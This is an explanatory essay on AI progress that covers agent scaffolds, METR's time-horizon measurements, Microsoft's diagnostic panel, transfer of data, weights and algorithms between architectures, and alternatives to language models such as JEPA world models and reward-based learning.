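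These figures can't be compared. One is for a general model on ten tasks in simulation, and the other is for specialised models on one kind of job in a real factory, where engineers can arrange the parts and prepare the robot for that job. The two figures may also measure success differently. If 96% is the success rate for each part, a robot would pack 20 parts without a mistake only 44% of the time (0.96^20). A fair test would use the same robot, tasks and preparation for both systems.

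Google's robot models are built on Gemini, so improvements in the general model help them too. Their movement training is narrower. It is still specific to robots, but less and less to one machine. The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* reports that the previous version, Gemini Robotics 2, could adapt to a new robot in a few hours, though it was slow and clumsy at fine work.

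### What a scaffold does

A scaffold leaves the model's weights alone. The simplest common kind, known as ReAct, runs a loop:

1. The software sends the model the task, some instructions and a list of tools, such as a command line.
2. The model replies with an action, for example a command that runs a program's tests.
3. The software carries out the command and adds the output to the model's prompt.
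4. The model chooses its next action, and so on until it submits an answer or runs out of its budget.

More elaborate scaffolds give the model several roles. In Triframe, a scaffold from the evaluation group METR, one copy of the model suggests a strategy before every action, several copies propose actions, and several more rate them. The software carries out only the highest-rated action.

METR measures a model's time horizon, a metric defined in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A model with a one-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person an hour. In *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), METR compared its general scaffolds with commercial ones that Anthropic and OpenAI had tuned for their own models. It ran Claude Opus 4.5 in ReAct and Claude Code, and GPT-5 in Triframe and Codex.

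The commercial scaffolds were no better. METR randomly redrew the results many times to allow for luck in the choice of tasks. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the redraws, and Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%. Giving Claude Code four times as many tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) barely changed its result. In METR's early measurements, Opus 4.5 seemed to do better in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe, so extra structure that helps one model may hinder another.

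The test was somewhat unfair to the commercial products, because people normally watch them and step in. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering further help, although no user was present. A scaffold also does things that a time horizon doesn't measure, such as limiting what a model may change and giving it access to a company's files, which a better model still needs.

Changing the model made far more difference. Joel Becker of METR, in a 2025 talk for AI Engineer, put the horizon at about 4 minutes for Claude 3 Opus, released in March 2024, and 15 minutes for o1-preview, released that September. In November 2025, METR estimated 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, about 40 times the figure for Claude 3 Opus. The scaffolds weren't identical, but newer models also do better when they are. The developers of mini-SWE-agent ran successive models in the same roughly 100-line scaffold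 on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. GPT-4o solved 22% of the problems, GPT-4.1 40% and GPT-5 65%.

Newer models also do some of what scaffolds used to do. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how, while playing unfamiliar games, the model made its own tools, invented a compact notation for objects and rules, and selected which notes to carry forward. A developer would once have had to design that kind of memory in advance.

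### A panel of simulated doctors

Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, is better evidence for scaffolds. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) tested it on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The system starts with two or three sentences about a patient and must then ask questions or order tests before committing to a diagnosis. A second model has the case file and reveals only what the system asks for.

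In MAI-DxO, one language model plays five doctors. The first keeps a ranked list of the most likely diseases, and the second picks tests that would tell them apart. A third argues against the leading diagnosis, a fourth looks for cheaper tests and a fifth checks for errors. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. OpenAI's o3 model, working alone, suspected that an antibiotic was the cause, ordered a brain scan and got the diagnosis wrong after $3,431 of tests and visits. MAI-DxO asked whether the patient had swallowed hand sanitiser and reached the right diagnosis for $795.

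Nori and colleagues developed the procedure mainly on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, then tried it on models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI, DeepSeek and Meta. The procedure raised accuracy by 11 percentage points on average. The gains were statistically significant for every model except o3 and o4-mini, which were already strong. Microsoft published further results in *Science* in October 2026. The figures below for GPT-5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash come from Begeek's *DxO* (2026), and those for o3 from the 2025 study.

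| Model | Accuracy alone | With MAI-DxO | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.4% | almost 69% | about 22 |
| o3 | 78.6% | 81.9% | 3.3 |
| GPT-5 | 78.9% | about 83% | just over 4 |
| GPT-5.5 | about 72% | almost 87% | about 15 |

So the procedure worked on models from different companies, and it usually helped weak models most, but Gemini 2.5 Flash with the panel still did worse than GPT-5 without it. GPT-5.5 was an exception. On its own it scored below the older GPT-5, and the panel more than made up the difference, so a new general model can make a scaffold more valuable. On emergency cases, which were more typical, the panel added almost nothing to the accuracy of either GPT model.

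The comparison in the 2025 study favours MAI-DxO in one respect, because the models working alone got a very short prompt that told them to ask for enough tests and didn't mention cost. With the panel, o3's average bill fell from $7,850 to $4,735, but adding a sentence about saving money to the short prompt might have achieved some of that. A longer prompt might also have produced part of the gain in accuracy.

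### When narrow work pays

For a business, the simplest rule is that specialised work pays if

$$v\times m>c$$

where v is its value per month over using a general model alone, m is the number of months until a general model catches up, and c is its cost.

Suppose a company spends $120,000 on a scaffold that saves it $15,000 a month. The company breaks even after 8 months. It is $60,000 ahead if a general model catches up after 12 months, but it loses $30,000 if the model catches up after 6.

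This assumes the scaffold keeps its full value until the day it becomes useless. General models usually close the gap gradually. If the saving shrinks steadily from $15,000 a month to nothing over 12 months, it totals $90,000 and the company loses $30,000. But the company might also be left with something useful, such as a set of test cases worth $40,000 for choosing and checking the next model, which would put it $10,000 ahead.

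To catch up with a specialised system, a general model has to match it on price as well as quality. Stockfish runs on a phone, so a language model that played chess equally well would still cost more per move. Specialised systems can last a long time when the task is fixed and people need it done millions of times.

None of this measures progress towards general AI. A scaffold that fills in one company's forms could repay its cost in a month without helping anyone build a more capable model. DeepMind didn't sell AlphaProof, but theorem-proving data went into the training of the Gemini model that won gold a year later. DeepMind hasn't published how much of that data came from AlphaProof, or how the model would have done without it.

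The two kinds of value can also conflict. Microsoft's cases come with a simulated patient and a grader, which is nearly all an RL environment needs. A lab could reward its next model for diagnosing such cases correctly and cheaply, using the panel's successful attempts as examples. The more the model learned from them, the sooner hospitals could stop using the panel.

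## Do data, trained weights, algorithms and chips carry over to other architectures?

The general models that overtook AlphaProof were mostly transformers, like the general models before them. Developers changed their size and training but kept the architecture. A new architecture is a bigger change than a new model version but a smaller one than a new route, because the network usually still learns from text in much the same way. Researchers can study the effects of changing architecture directly, since several architectures for language models now exist and small versions take little compute to train. Anything that fails to carry over between these architectures is unlikely to help with a route as different as brain emulation.

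### Seven years of text and models

Forecasters usually divide AI progress into more computation and "algorithmic progress", which covers everything else. Beren Millidge of Zyphra thinks much of this algorithmic progress is really better data. His best example is Qwen3, an open Chinese model whose architecture and training setup are practically the same as those of Llama 2, a much weaker model. He attributes the difference mainly to Qwen3's training text, which was much closer to the tasks people test models on and included a lot of synthetic maths and code.

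Labs now pay experts to write out examples of their reasoning, which a network learns to imitate. Millidge also compares this to the expert systems of the 1980s, for which companies paid experts to turn their thinking into rules. Judging by what happened to Cyc, the examples should stay useful for longer than the rules did, because any method that learns from text can use them.

He had no detailed measurements, but he suggested training an old and a new architecture on old and new data, with the same amount of computation, to see which change mattered more. He said he would bet on the data.

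Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han published an experiment of this kind in September 2026. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one public model recipe (the architecture and training details) and one public text collection. The 2019 pair was GPT-2 and OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The 2025 pair was OLMo 2 and UltraFineWeb, a much larger collection that its makers filtered with a program trained to predict which text would improve a model. The models had learned from different text, so Patel and Han couldn't simply compare how well each one predicted text. They instead scored the models on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice.

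At 10^19 FLOP, moving from the 2019 text to the 2025 text had a compute multiplier of 12.0. Moving from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 recipe had a multiplier of 3.7. Patel and Han also trained all 49 pairs of recipe and text at about 3 × 10^18 FLOP and fitted the scores with a simple sum:

$$\text{score} = \text{average} + \text{effect of the recipe} + \text{effect of the text}$$

This explained 88% of the variance. For example, if a text collection adds five points to GPT-2's score, it also adds about five to OLMo 2's. The other 12% includes luck, because each pair had only one training run. People could therefore keep replacing the recipe without losing much of the value of the text.

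The savings in computation overlap more than the scores do. Without overlap, savings of 12.0 and 3.7 times would multiply to 44, but Patel and Han measured a joint gain of only 1.57 times a year, or about 15 times over six years. One possible reason is that both kinds of improvement help less in very small runs, where a 44-fold saving would have to show up.

All seven recipes were transformers, so the experiment can't show what happens when the architecture changes. The runs were also tiny, using less than a millionth of the computation that goes into a leading model. A small network has little capacity, so the choice of training text matters a lot. A large one can absorb plenty of mediocre text, and heavy filtering may leave it training on the same pages many times. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites a paper that found filtering helps at small scale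 but no filtering is best with enough computation. Model recipes may be worth more than 3.7, because much of the effort on them goes into keeping huge training runs from breaking down, work that small runs don't need.

*LLMs on the Line* (2025) provides some evidence from outside the transformer family. It compared small Llama transformers with small models of a different architecture, Mamba, trained on the same text collections. It plotted each model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, on one test against its loss on another. Changing the training text moved these curves more than changing the architecture did. The curves show which abilities develop together rather than how much computation the text saves, so they don't give a multiplier for Mamba.

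### Three ways of producing text

Weights are harder to reuse than text, and how hard depends on what the new network does with them.

Most language models are autoregressive, meaning they generate text from left to right, with each token based on the ones before it. A transformer does this with attention. For each position, it computes a query, which represents the information relevant there, and compares it with a key for every earlier token. It then combines the values attached to the tokens whose keys match best. The network must store keys and values for the whole text so far, and the total computation grows with the square of the text's length.

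A diffusion language model starts with a row of blanks and fills them in over repeated passes, often several at a time and in any order. It trains on text with a random share of the tokens hidden, and learns to restore them from the text on both sides.

A state-space model such as Mamba usually writes from left to right too, but it doesn't look back at earlier tokens. It keeps a summary h of fixed size and updates it at each token x:

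$$h_t=\Lambda_t h_{t-1}+B_t x_t,\qquad y_t=C_t h_t$$

Here Λ controls how quickly the old summary fades, B controls what the new token adds, and C controls what the layer outputs as y. A long text takes up no more memory than a short one, but the summary can lose details that a transformer would still have.

### Adding one model's training to another

Developers often make a diffusion language model out of an autoregressive one by copying its weights, letting every position see later tokens as well as earlier ones, and training the network to fill in blanks. Peng, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Retrain—Align*, also kept a frozen copy of the original model and penalised the new one when its internal activity drifted from the copy's. In a model with 1.7 billion weights, trained for the same number of steps, the penalty raised the share of programming problems solved at least once in ten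 tries from 31.1% to 40.5%. They conclude that what a model learns about language is universal, whatever order it writes in. Their experiment supports a narrower claim, because the diffusion model had the same layers as the original and started from its weights.

Until recently, converting a model meant doing its post-training again. Dream-7B is a diffusion model made from Qwen2.5-7B, and its developers gave it their own post-training even though Qwen's developers had already post-trained the original. Qin, Abdelraheem and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Diffusion Language Models with Autoregressive Post-Training Weights*, found that they could simply add the existing work on. They call the method A2D. Let A_b be the autoregressive model's weights after pretraining, A_p its weights after post-training, and D_b the weights of the converted diffusion model. Then

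$$\tau_A=A_p-A_b,\qquad D=D_b+\alpha\,\tau_A$$

τ_A lists how much post-training changed each weight, and α sets how strongly to apply those changes. The method needs no further training.

It raised Dream-7B's score on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, from 20.8% to 40.2%, slightly above the 38.4% that Dream's developers had reached with their own post-training. Most of the gains were smaller. In the tests of instruction tuning, the average gain was 4.8 points on the tasks that Qin and colleagues had not used to choose α. Two of three scores fell for DiffuCoder, a diffusion model for programming. A reasoning model's score on a hard maths contest rose from 5.8% to 21.2%, far below the 71.7% it reached with its own post-training.

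The method works even though the two kinds of post-training change the weights in almost unrelated ways. Qin and colleagues trained Qwen and Dream on the same 100,000 maths examples and compared the resulting updates. A similarity of 1 would mean that the updates pointed in the same direction, and 0 that they had nothing in common. The similarity was 0.009 for maths and 0.016 in a matching experiment on coding. Different weight changes can still have the same effect. In a toy network whose output is the sum of two weights, raising either weight by 1 has the same effect, although the two changes have a similarity of 0. Qin and colleagues found that the two updates altered the diffusion model's internal activity in much more similar ways than they altered the weights.

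Dream descends from Qwen, however, and still has much of the structure that Qwen's post-training acted on. The method failed in reverse: adding Dream's post-training to Qwen lowered its MATH-500 score from 17.4% to 16.2%, probably because Dream's update relied on changes that Qwen had never gone through. Updates from further pretraining, which were 70 to 82 times as large, didn't transfer either. A2D therefore shows that post-training can carry over when the way a model generates text changes, which is easier than transferring it to a network with a different training history.

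### From attention to a running summary

Mamba has no queries or keys, so a developer can't add a transformer's attention weights to it. But Mamba and attention are mathematically related. Attention normally includes a step called softmax, which turns the match scores into shares that add up to one. Without that step, attention can also be computed as a running summary, in which keys correspond to Mamba's B, queries to C and values to x.

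Moudgil, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Attention to Mamba*, used this connection to convert Pythia-1B, a transformer with about a billion weights:

1. They replaced each attention layer with a version that has no softmax, and trained small added networks until its output imitated the original's. This took 1 billion tokens.
2. They used the result to set the starting weights of a modified Mamba layer, then trained nearly the whole model on another 9 billion tokens.

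The converted model reached a perplexity of 14.01, against 13.86 for the original. (Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better.) Pythia was trained on 300 billion tokens, about thirty times as many as the conversion used. Counting only tokens, the saving ratio from earlier would be about 0.97. When Moudgil and colleagues distilled straight into Mamba, the perplexity stayed above 100.

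The near-tie in perplexity overstates how well the converted model matches the original, because the converted model had just trained on text from the same collection as the test. It did worse than the original on most of the other tests. The largest drop was on Lambada, where the original, Pythia, scored 42.1% and the converted model 32.7%. Lambada tests whether a model can supply the last word of a passage. In about 80% of the passages that word has already appeared, so a transformer can look back and find it, while Mamba must have kept it in its summary. Moudgil and colleagues also replaced only the attention layers and copied the rest of the network, so the conversion was partly ordinary reuse of a transformer's weights.

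*Attention Bridge* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gives a cleaner test of distillation, because its Mamba students started from random weights. They learned to classify ImageNet photographs with help from a trained transformer. Small temporary networks translated between the student's internal signals and the teacher's keys and queries. With only 1% of the training photographs, a small student got 11.2% right when trained alone, 20.4% with ordinary distillation and 27.8% with the translating networks. With 20% of the photographs, the scores were 41.5%, 42.7% and 49.4%. Putting the transformer's attention directly into Mamba made Mamba's performance collapse.

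### Models with no common ancestor

Models trained separately by different companies can share internal mechanisms. Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026), in *Who Asks, Who Answers*, found at least one mechanism shared by Alibaba's Qwen3.5 and IBM's Granite-4.0-H. Both models are hybrids with many summary-keeping layers and a few attention layers, but their summary-keeping layers use different designs.

Zeng and colleagues tested models on looking up a word in a list of eight pairs, such as "mango=wood". They found a block of summary layers that identifies which entry the question is about, so that an attention layer can fetch the answer. They gave two models the same list but different questions, and moved this block's output from one model to the other. When they moved it from the smallest Qwen3.5 to a small Granite, Granite answered Qwen's question 98% of the time. Moving it from Granite to Qwen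 worked 91% of the time.

They then replaced Granite's block with Qwen's. Granite's accuracy was 1% without the block and 92% with the replacement. In a larger pair of models, the same swap gave Granite 94%, but Qwen scored only 46% with Granite's blocks. In this version of the test, Qwen scored 35% with the block missing and 75% with its own block.

Zeng and colleagues did this without changing either model's weights, but they had to fit a translation between the two models' internal signals, using examples from both models as they ran. Both models must therefore already exist, so the method doesn't reduce the work of building the second one. The result is good evidence that separate training runs can arrive at similar solutions, at least for looking up a word in a short list.

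*Agora* (Zhang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested transfer to an untrained network, the case a developer would care about. The network had 119.6 million weights and alternated attention layers with state-space layers. Thirteen accounts run by AI coding agents had to fill in the weights using 141 existing models, none of which matched its dimensions. They could run the existing models and examine their weights, but could not train the new network or use any training text.

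In the first recorded attempt, an account copied pieces of GPT-2 and Mamba into the new network. The network then needed 4.68 bits to encode each byte of test text, worse than the 3.39 bits it needed with random weights. About half an hour later, the same account instead used GPT-2's predictions to estimate how common each token is, and the result fell to 2.52 bits. Within hours, several agents were tabulating which tokens tend to follow each of the 50,257 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary, and compressing the table into the new network's input and output weights.

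After nearly twelve days, the best score was 1.899. A normally trained GPT-2 of about the same size scores around 1.0, so the agents had closed 62% of the gap between random and trained weights. But nearly all of the improvement came from a table of which token follows which, which anyone with a large amount of text can make by counting. The first 18 scored attempts produced about 98% of the gain, although the agents tried to use the deeper layers in many of the other 1,106. Almost nothing the donor models had learned about longer passages carried over.

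The experiment didn't allow training, so it doesn't show that the donors would be useless to a developer who could distil them. But distillation requires the new network to produce the same kind of output as the donor. Even in the Agora experiment, a donor that divided text into different tokens made the result worse.

### How much of the progress was in the algorithms

A developer can copy data and weights, but algorithms are more often ideas, and it is hard to tell which would help in a different network. Researchers had estimated that better algorithms made language-model training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues looked for the individual improvements behind that number. They changed one component of a small transformer at a time and measured how much computation it then needed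 to reach the same result.

All the tested changes combined gave a gain of less than 10 times. Multiplying their separate gains would have given 21.7 times, but combining the changes in one model gave only 7.9 times. Even with generous estimates for untested improvements, such as better data, the total gain at small scale stayed below 100 times.

Most of the missing gain seems to come from improvements that depend on scale, above all the transformer's advantage over the LSTM, which grows with scale. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated the trends from their small models to 2023 compute budgets, about 10^22 FLOP.

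| Change | Estimated multiplier at 2023 scale | Share of the total, on a log scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Better balance of network size and text | 3.7 | 16% |
| All the improvements that don't depend on scale | 2.6 | 12% |
| Together | about 3,360 | 100% |

The improved balance came from the 2022 Chinchilla paper, which showed that developers should increase training text in proportion to network size. Earlier advice was to put more of the computing budget into size, a mistake that hardly mattered in small runs.

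These multipliers are long extrapolations, since the largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million weights. They also depend on a fair comparison with LSTMs, which few people have tried to tune at large scale, and they leave a factor of 6.5 unexplained. Forethought thinks the dependence on scale may be even stronger. Gundlach and colleagues counted mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few specialised parts of the network, as a constant twofold gain, but two other papers estimate sevenfold and twentyfold gains that keep growing with computation.

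The largest entry in the table, a factor of 352, is the advantage of using a transformer, so a rival architecture would lose it and need an advantage of its own. If that advantage also grows with scale, researchers with small budgets could easily discard the right idea. But an improvement of this kind can outweigh bad engineering. Forethought points out that even a badly built transformer would clearly beat an LSTM today.

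### Gains that stay with one setup

Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, separates improvements that people often count together. He estimates that general gains in learning since 2018, such as better network components and rules for updating weights, amount to perhaps a factor of 10, not counting the transformer itself. Patel and Han measured a broadly similar factor of 3.7 from 2019 onwards. His other categories are techniques for handling long texts, optimisation for a particular setup, better data, and changes such as reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) that give a model new abilities instead of making training more efficient.

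Optimisation for one setup includes fitting the work to a certain chip, dividing it among thousands of chips and storing numbers with fewer digits. It can make a careless first version many times faster, Byrnes thinks perhaps 20 times, but the gains are limited because chips can't be busy more than 100% of the time. Much of the work must also be redone when the setup changes. Suppose a company keeps its chips 60% busy, then buys more of them, and the extra communication cuts this to 40%. If its engineers get back to 60%, they make training 1.5 times faster but only restore the old level of efficiency. Another architecture would need most of that work done again. Byrnes suspects that some of the large yearly gains AI companies report include gains of this kind, which the figures for growth in computing power already count.

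A new architecture can also make old work unnecessary. Engineers have spent years reducing the memory that transformers need for long texts, because the store of keys and values grows with every token. In the Apple experiment, Pythia needed 2,048 mebibytes of this memory for one text of about 16,000 tokens, while the converted Mamba model needed 32. The Mamba model would have needed the same 32 for a text a sixteenth as long. Techniques for shrinking the transformer's store are of little use to a network that doesn't have one. This work therefore adds nothing to the savings in the saving ratio, but the new architecture doesn't need a replacement for it.

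Byrnes checks his breakdown against the cost of reproducing GPT-2. OpenAI's training run cost about $43,000 in 2019, and by early 2026 a program called nanochat could match its results on one set of tests for $73, about 600 times less. He suggests this reduction might combine factors of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from optimisation and 8 from better data. He wrote the post quickly and says he is not an expert on training language models, so these are rough guesses.

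They are still useful for a rough calculation. Suppose a new architecture could use today's chips and text as well as a transformer does, but none of the improvements in algorithms or optimisation. The cost of the same result would still fall by a factor of 6 × 8 = 48, to about $900, which is twelve times the cost with nanochat but only about 2% of the original price. So a small group could afford to try a new architecture even if most of the specialised engineering didn't carry over. The calculation doesn't apply to a method that learns without text, the kind Byrnes expects to matter most.

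### The hardware lottery

The factor of 6 for hardware assumes that the new architecture suits existing chips. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) says that an idea wins this lottery if it fits the available chips and software, whether or not it is better than the alternatives.

Unsuitable hardware held neural networks back for decades. Researchers had most of the necessary algorithms by the end of the 1980s, but ordinary processors carry out long sequences of varied instructions and are slow at multiplying matrices (large tables of numbers). A network layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs needs a million multiplications, none of which depends on another, and GPUs can do thousands of them at once. In 2012, Google researchers used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later, another team did the same job with two processor cores and four GPUs. Hand-coded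 knowledge had better software support, because LISP and Prolog, the favourite programming languages of AI researchers until the mid-1990s, were designed for symbols and logic.

Transformers suit GPUs very well because both attention and the layers between consist mostly of large matrix multiplications. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) describes a self-reinforcing process in which a design that trains efficiently attracts better tools, larger experiments and more investment, until its dominance looks inevitable.

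Mamba shows how a competing design can be adapted to GPUs. Its update rule seems to require processing text one token at a time, which would leave most of a GPU idle. Its inventors found ways around this, and Mamba-2 uses a simpler update that can run on the GPU's matrix-multiplying units. Moudgil and colleagues chose Mamba-2 for their conversion because the available code for the original Mamba didn't use those units and couldn't handle a summary as large as theirs. The original is mathematically more flexible, but the extra flexibility brought no benefit in early trials, so the hardware probably didn't rule out anything valuable here.

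Researchers designed capsule networks to fix weaknesses of the usual image-recognition networks, such as trouble with rotated objects. The new operations ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on GPUs and Google's AI chips. That doesn't prove capsule networks were a good idea, and Hooker accepts that it is hard to know how an idea would have done on different hardware.

Spiking networks provide the best recent evidence on methods that don't suit GPUs. Like real neurons, their artificial neurons send a pulse only when their input is strong enough, so they are silent much of the time. A chip can save energy by skipping the silent neurons, but a GPU normally multiplies by their zeros anyway. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) mentions one spiking language model, SpikeGPT, whose reported energy use is about five times lower on chips designed for pulses.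 SpikeGPT's largest version had only 216 million weights, and the survey describes research on spiking language models as still small.

Spiking also makes a model worse at predicting text, though less so as training grows. *Compute-Optimal Scaling Laws for Spiking Language Models* (2026) compares a spiking network with a non-spiking network of the same basic design, RWKV, which also keeps a running summary. The spiking version's perplexity was about 40% higher at 3 × 10^17 FLOP and about 25% higher at 10^19 FLOP. If the gap in loss kept shrinking by the same amount for each tenfold increase in computation, it would close at around 10^22 FLOP, but nobody has trained one of these networks at anything like that scale. RWKV itself remained behind the transformer by a nearly constant amount, so a spiking network that matched RWKV would still trail the transformer.

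Some developers of spiking models start from transformers. *SpikingBrain* (2025) describes a method for converting existing open models into spiking ones. The resulting system can represent pulses as whole numbers, which lets it run on ordinary chips. Its developers trained it on chips from MetaX, a Chinese company, and had to adapt the training software, the basic operations and the way the chips share work. So they could reuse weights from conventional models more easily than code written for Nvidia's hardware.

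If spiking networks turn out to be better, someone will have to pay for chips that suit them. Hooker estimated that developing a new chip costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two to three years. Large AI companies could easily afford that now, but a chip is worth making only if people will use it for more than about three years. Investors would want good results from spiking networks before paying for the chips, but researchers may need the chips to get those results.

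## Would work on language models shorten the path to a very different kind of AI?

A spiking network that predicts text is still a language model, so its developers can reuse other people's text, tests and sometimes weights. Developers whose method doesn't learn by predicting text would have less to reuse. In their 2008 debate, Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky disagreed about Cyc and also discussed how much one AI project could take from another.

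### Sharing between AI projects

Yudkowsky argued in *Permitted Possibilities and Locality* (2008) that AIs would rarely share knowledge or improvements. A programmer building a chess player could get a database of past games, but not what another program had learned from them. If two AIs saw an apple for the first time, each would form its own concept of it, and their thoughts would in effect be in different languages even if both ran the same code. To share knowledge, they would need a language designed for the purpose. Sharing would be far harder between AIs with different designs, and a new program would do better to learn everything again from the raw examples. He likewise expected improvements to stay with the AI that made them, because an AI could change its own code much more easily than it could sell the change to an AI with different code. One project might therefore get far ahead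 of all the others.

Hanson answered three days later that so many incompatible designs were a sign of a young field. New technologies take many forms at first, as when some early cars ran on steam, and then settle on one. After that, companies compete on small variations, and loners with odd standards fall behind. He expected AI projects to share more as their designs converged. He also thought an AI would need a huge stock of accumulated content, and called it "pure fantasy" that raw data and the right architecture would be enough.

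In *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, 1a3orn sided with Yudkowsky about Cyc but with Hanson on both points about sharing. Most developers now use neural networks, usually transformers, so a better transformer helps with speech, images and text. Developers routinely build new systems on the internal encodings of old ones. They can also average the weights of two image generators that started from the same model and get a sensible mixture.

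Some readers thought 1a3orn had this backwards. One wrote that two language models could hardly exchange knowledge except by one training on the other's outputs. Another pointed out that labs mostly throw old models away and train new ones from scratch, as Yudkowsky would have predicted. A third replied that averaging works for language models too, provided they share starting weights and early training, but that condition rules out nearly every pair of models from different companies.

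Later experiments support 1a3orn for related models and the objectors for unrelated ones. A2D transferred post-training between a model and its descendant, while the agents in the Agora experiment extracted little more than a table of neighbouring tokens from 141 unrelated models. Hanson was right that designs would converge, and most of the sharing follows from that. But knowledge usually moves between labs today in the way Yudkowsky described as the fallback, where one side supplies examples and the other repeats the learning. The shared language turned out to be ordinary text. Pretraining comes quite close to what Hanson dismissed as "pure fantasy", so that dismissal now looks wrong, though he could fairly say that the text is full of the human content he thought necessary.

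Hanson's success is of limited use in judging a very different kind of AI, because its developers would be leaving the common standard. They would be roughly where Yudkowsky thought everyone was in 2008, with plenty of data and hardware but unable to use anyone else's learned content. How much they would lose depends on how different their method is.

### World models keep most of the equipment

Yann LeCun left Meta in late 2025, after about twelve years as its chief AI scientist, and started Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) in Paris. He considers language models a dead end, as Dina reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (2026). His alternative is a joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. Suppose a robot's camera shows x, the robot takes action a, and the camera then shows y. An encoder E reduces each picture to a list of numbers, and a predictor P uses the earlier list and the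 action to guess the later list. Training reduces the error

$$\lVert P(E(x),a)-E(y)\rVert^2$$

The network never has to predict the picture itself, so it can ignore details such as how each leaf moves in the background. But an encoder could avoid all errors by giving every picture the same list, so developers have to add something that keeps the lists different. In July 2026 Pascale Fung of AMI argued that JEPA has a structural advantage over world models that generate pictures, according to Leiphone's *AI 迈向现实世界，世界模型不可或缺*.

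That formula doesn't involve language, but it uses some of the same equipment as language models. V-JEPA 2, which Meta released in June 2025 while LeCun was still there, is a transformer trained on more than a million hours of video. After further training on 62 hours of robot recordings, it could plan movements for robot arms in laboratories that had supplied none of the recordings. Meta's researchers reused the transformer, the chips and internet video, but the planning didn't depend on a language model's weights.

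AMI raised $1.03 billion at a $3.5 billion valuation from investors including Nvidia, according to Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026). Built In's *Yann LeCun Thinks We’re Building AI All Wrong* reports that AMI publishes research and that LeCun regards open source as essential, so the kind of sharing Hanson describes would continue. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) describes preprints from late May, by researchers close to LeCun, that support JEPA's training target in theory but find current models brittle. In September, Michael Rabbat, AMI's vice-president for world models, said the company was still in a research and building phase and would not discuss products.

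World Labs is the company of Fei-Fei Li, who led the work on ImageNet. Its *Atlas* (2026) introduces a model that takes in text, images, video and 3D scenes, and can produce up to a minute of video from a chosen camera path. The company reports that Atlas rebuilds real scenes in 3D better than leading systems built only for that task, and that it keeps improving with more training compute. Atlas is a transformer that combines step-by-step generation with diffusion, and World Labs pretrained it from scratch. So the company kept the architecture, the chips and the general recipe of scaling up, but started with new weights. Atlas is also the kind of world model that Fung argued against, because it generates pictures.

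These world models therefore differ from language models much less than the dispute suggests. If LeCun turns out to be right, companies will have wasted a lot of training runs and post-training, but they will probably own the right chips and employ people who know how to use them.

### Learning without human examples

David Silver and Richard Sutton object mainly to language models getting their knowledge from human text. Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, now valued at $5 billion according to Kahn, is giving up that text but still using large data centres.

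The rules of Go determine who has won. Most useful work has no such rules, so an agent that learns by reward needs something to practise in and something to grade it. AI labs have already bought many simulated offices and websites for training language models, and a program that checks a finished spreadsheet works whatever kind of network filled it in. But an agent that starts with random weights couldn't read the instructions, so it would have to learn language first or practise in simpler worlds.

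Sutton sees less value in simulations. Constantin reports that Sutton left Keen, the programmer John Carmack's company, in July 2026, and he has since founded Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed. Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* gives their view that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent has to keep updating what it knows. They call synthetic data "a big mistake". Sutton thinks language models are about a quarter of intelligence, but he doesn't plan to build the rest on top of them, so they haven't necessarily saved him a quarter of the work.

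Sutton and Javed say that catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old skills as it learns new ones, is "totally curable" with the ideas behind a method called continual backpropagation. Sutton published the method in *Nature* in 2024 with Shibhansh Dohare and others. They first trained ordinary networks on thousands of small image-recognition tasks in a row. Accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about what a much simpler linear model achieves. Continual backpropagation tracks how much each unit contributes and occasionally resets a few of the least useful ones to fresh random weights, so the network always has some units ready to learn. Networks trained this way kept learning new tasks well, but the experiment didn't test whether they remembered the old ones.

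The method works on ordinary neural networks, so a lab could try it on a language model too. Ideas from a rival route can thus be used in the main one, which matters for the argument over brain-like AI below. But Sutton's target is 20 watts, and one of Nvidia's H100 chips can use 700, so the finished system would need hardware that today's data centres don't have.

Oak Lab is only a few months old, and most of the news from Ineffable has been about money, staff and hardware. Neither has yet shown a general learner that can do what language models do.

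### A simple core of intelligence

Steven Byrnes expects that whatever eventually replaces language models will need very little engineering. He works on making brain-like AI safe, and he hopes nobody learns how to build it before that work is done. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) predicts that language models will never be able to do things like start a company and grow it to a billion dollars in annual revenue without human help, whatever scaffolds and post-training developers add. Since people can do such things, some algorithm can too.

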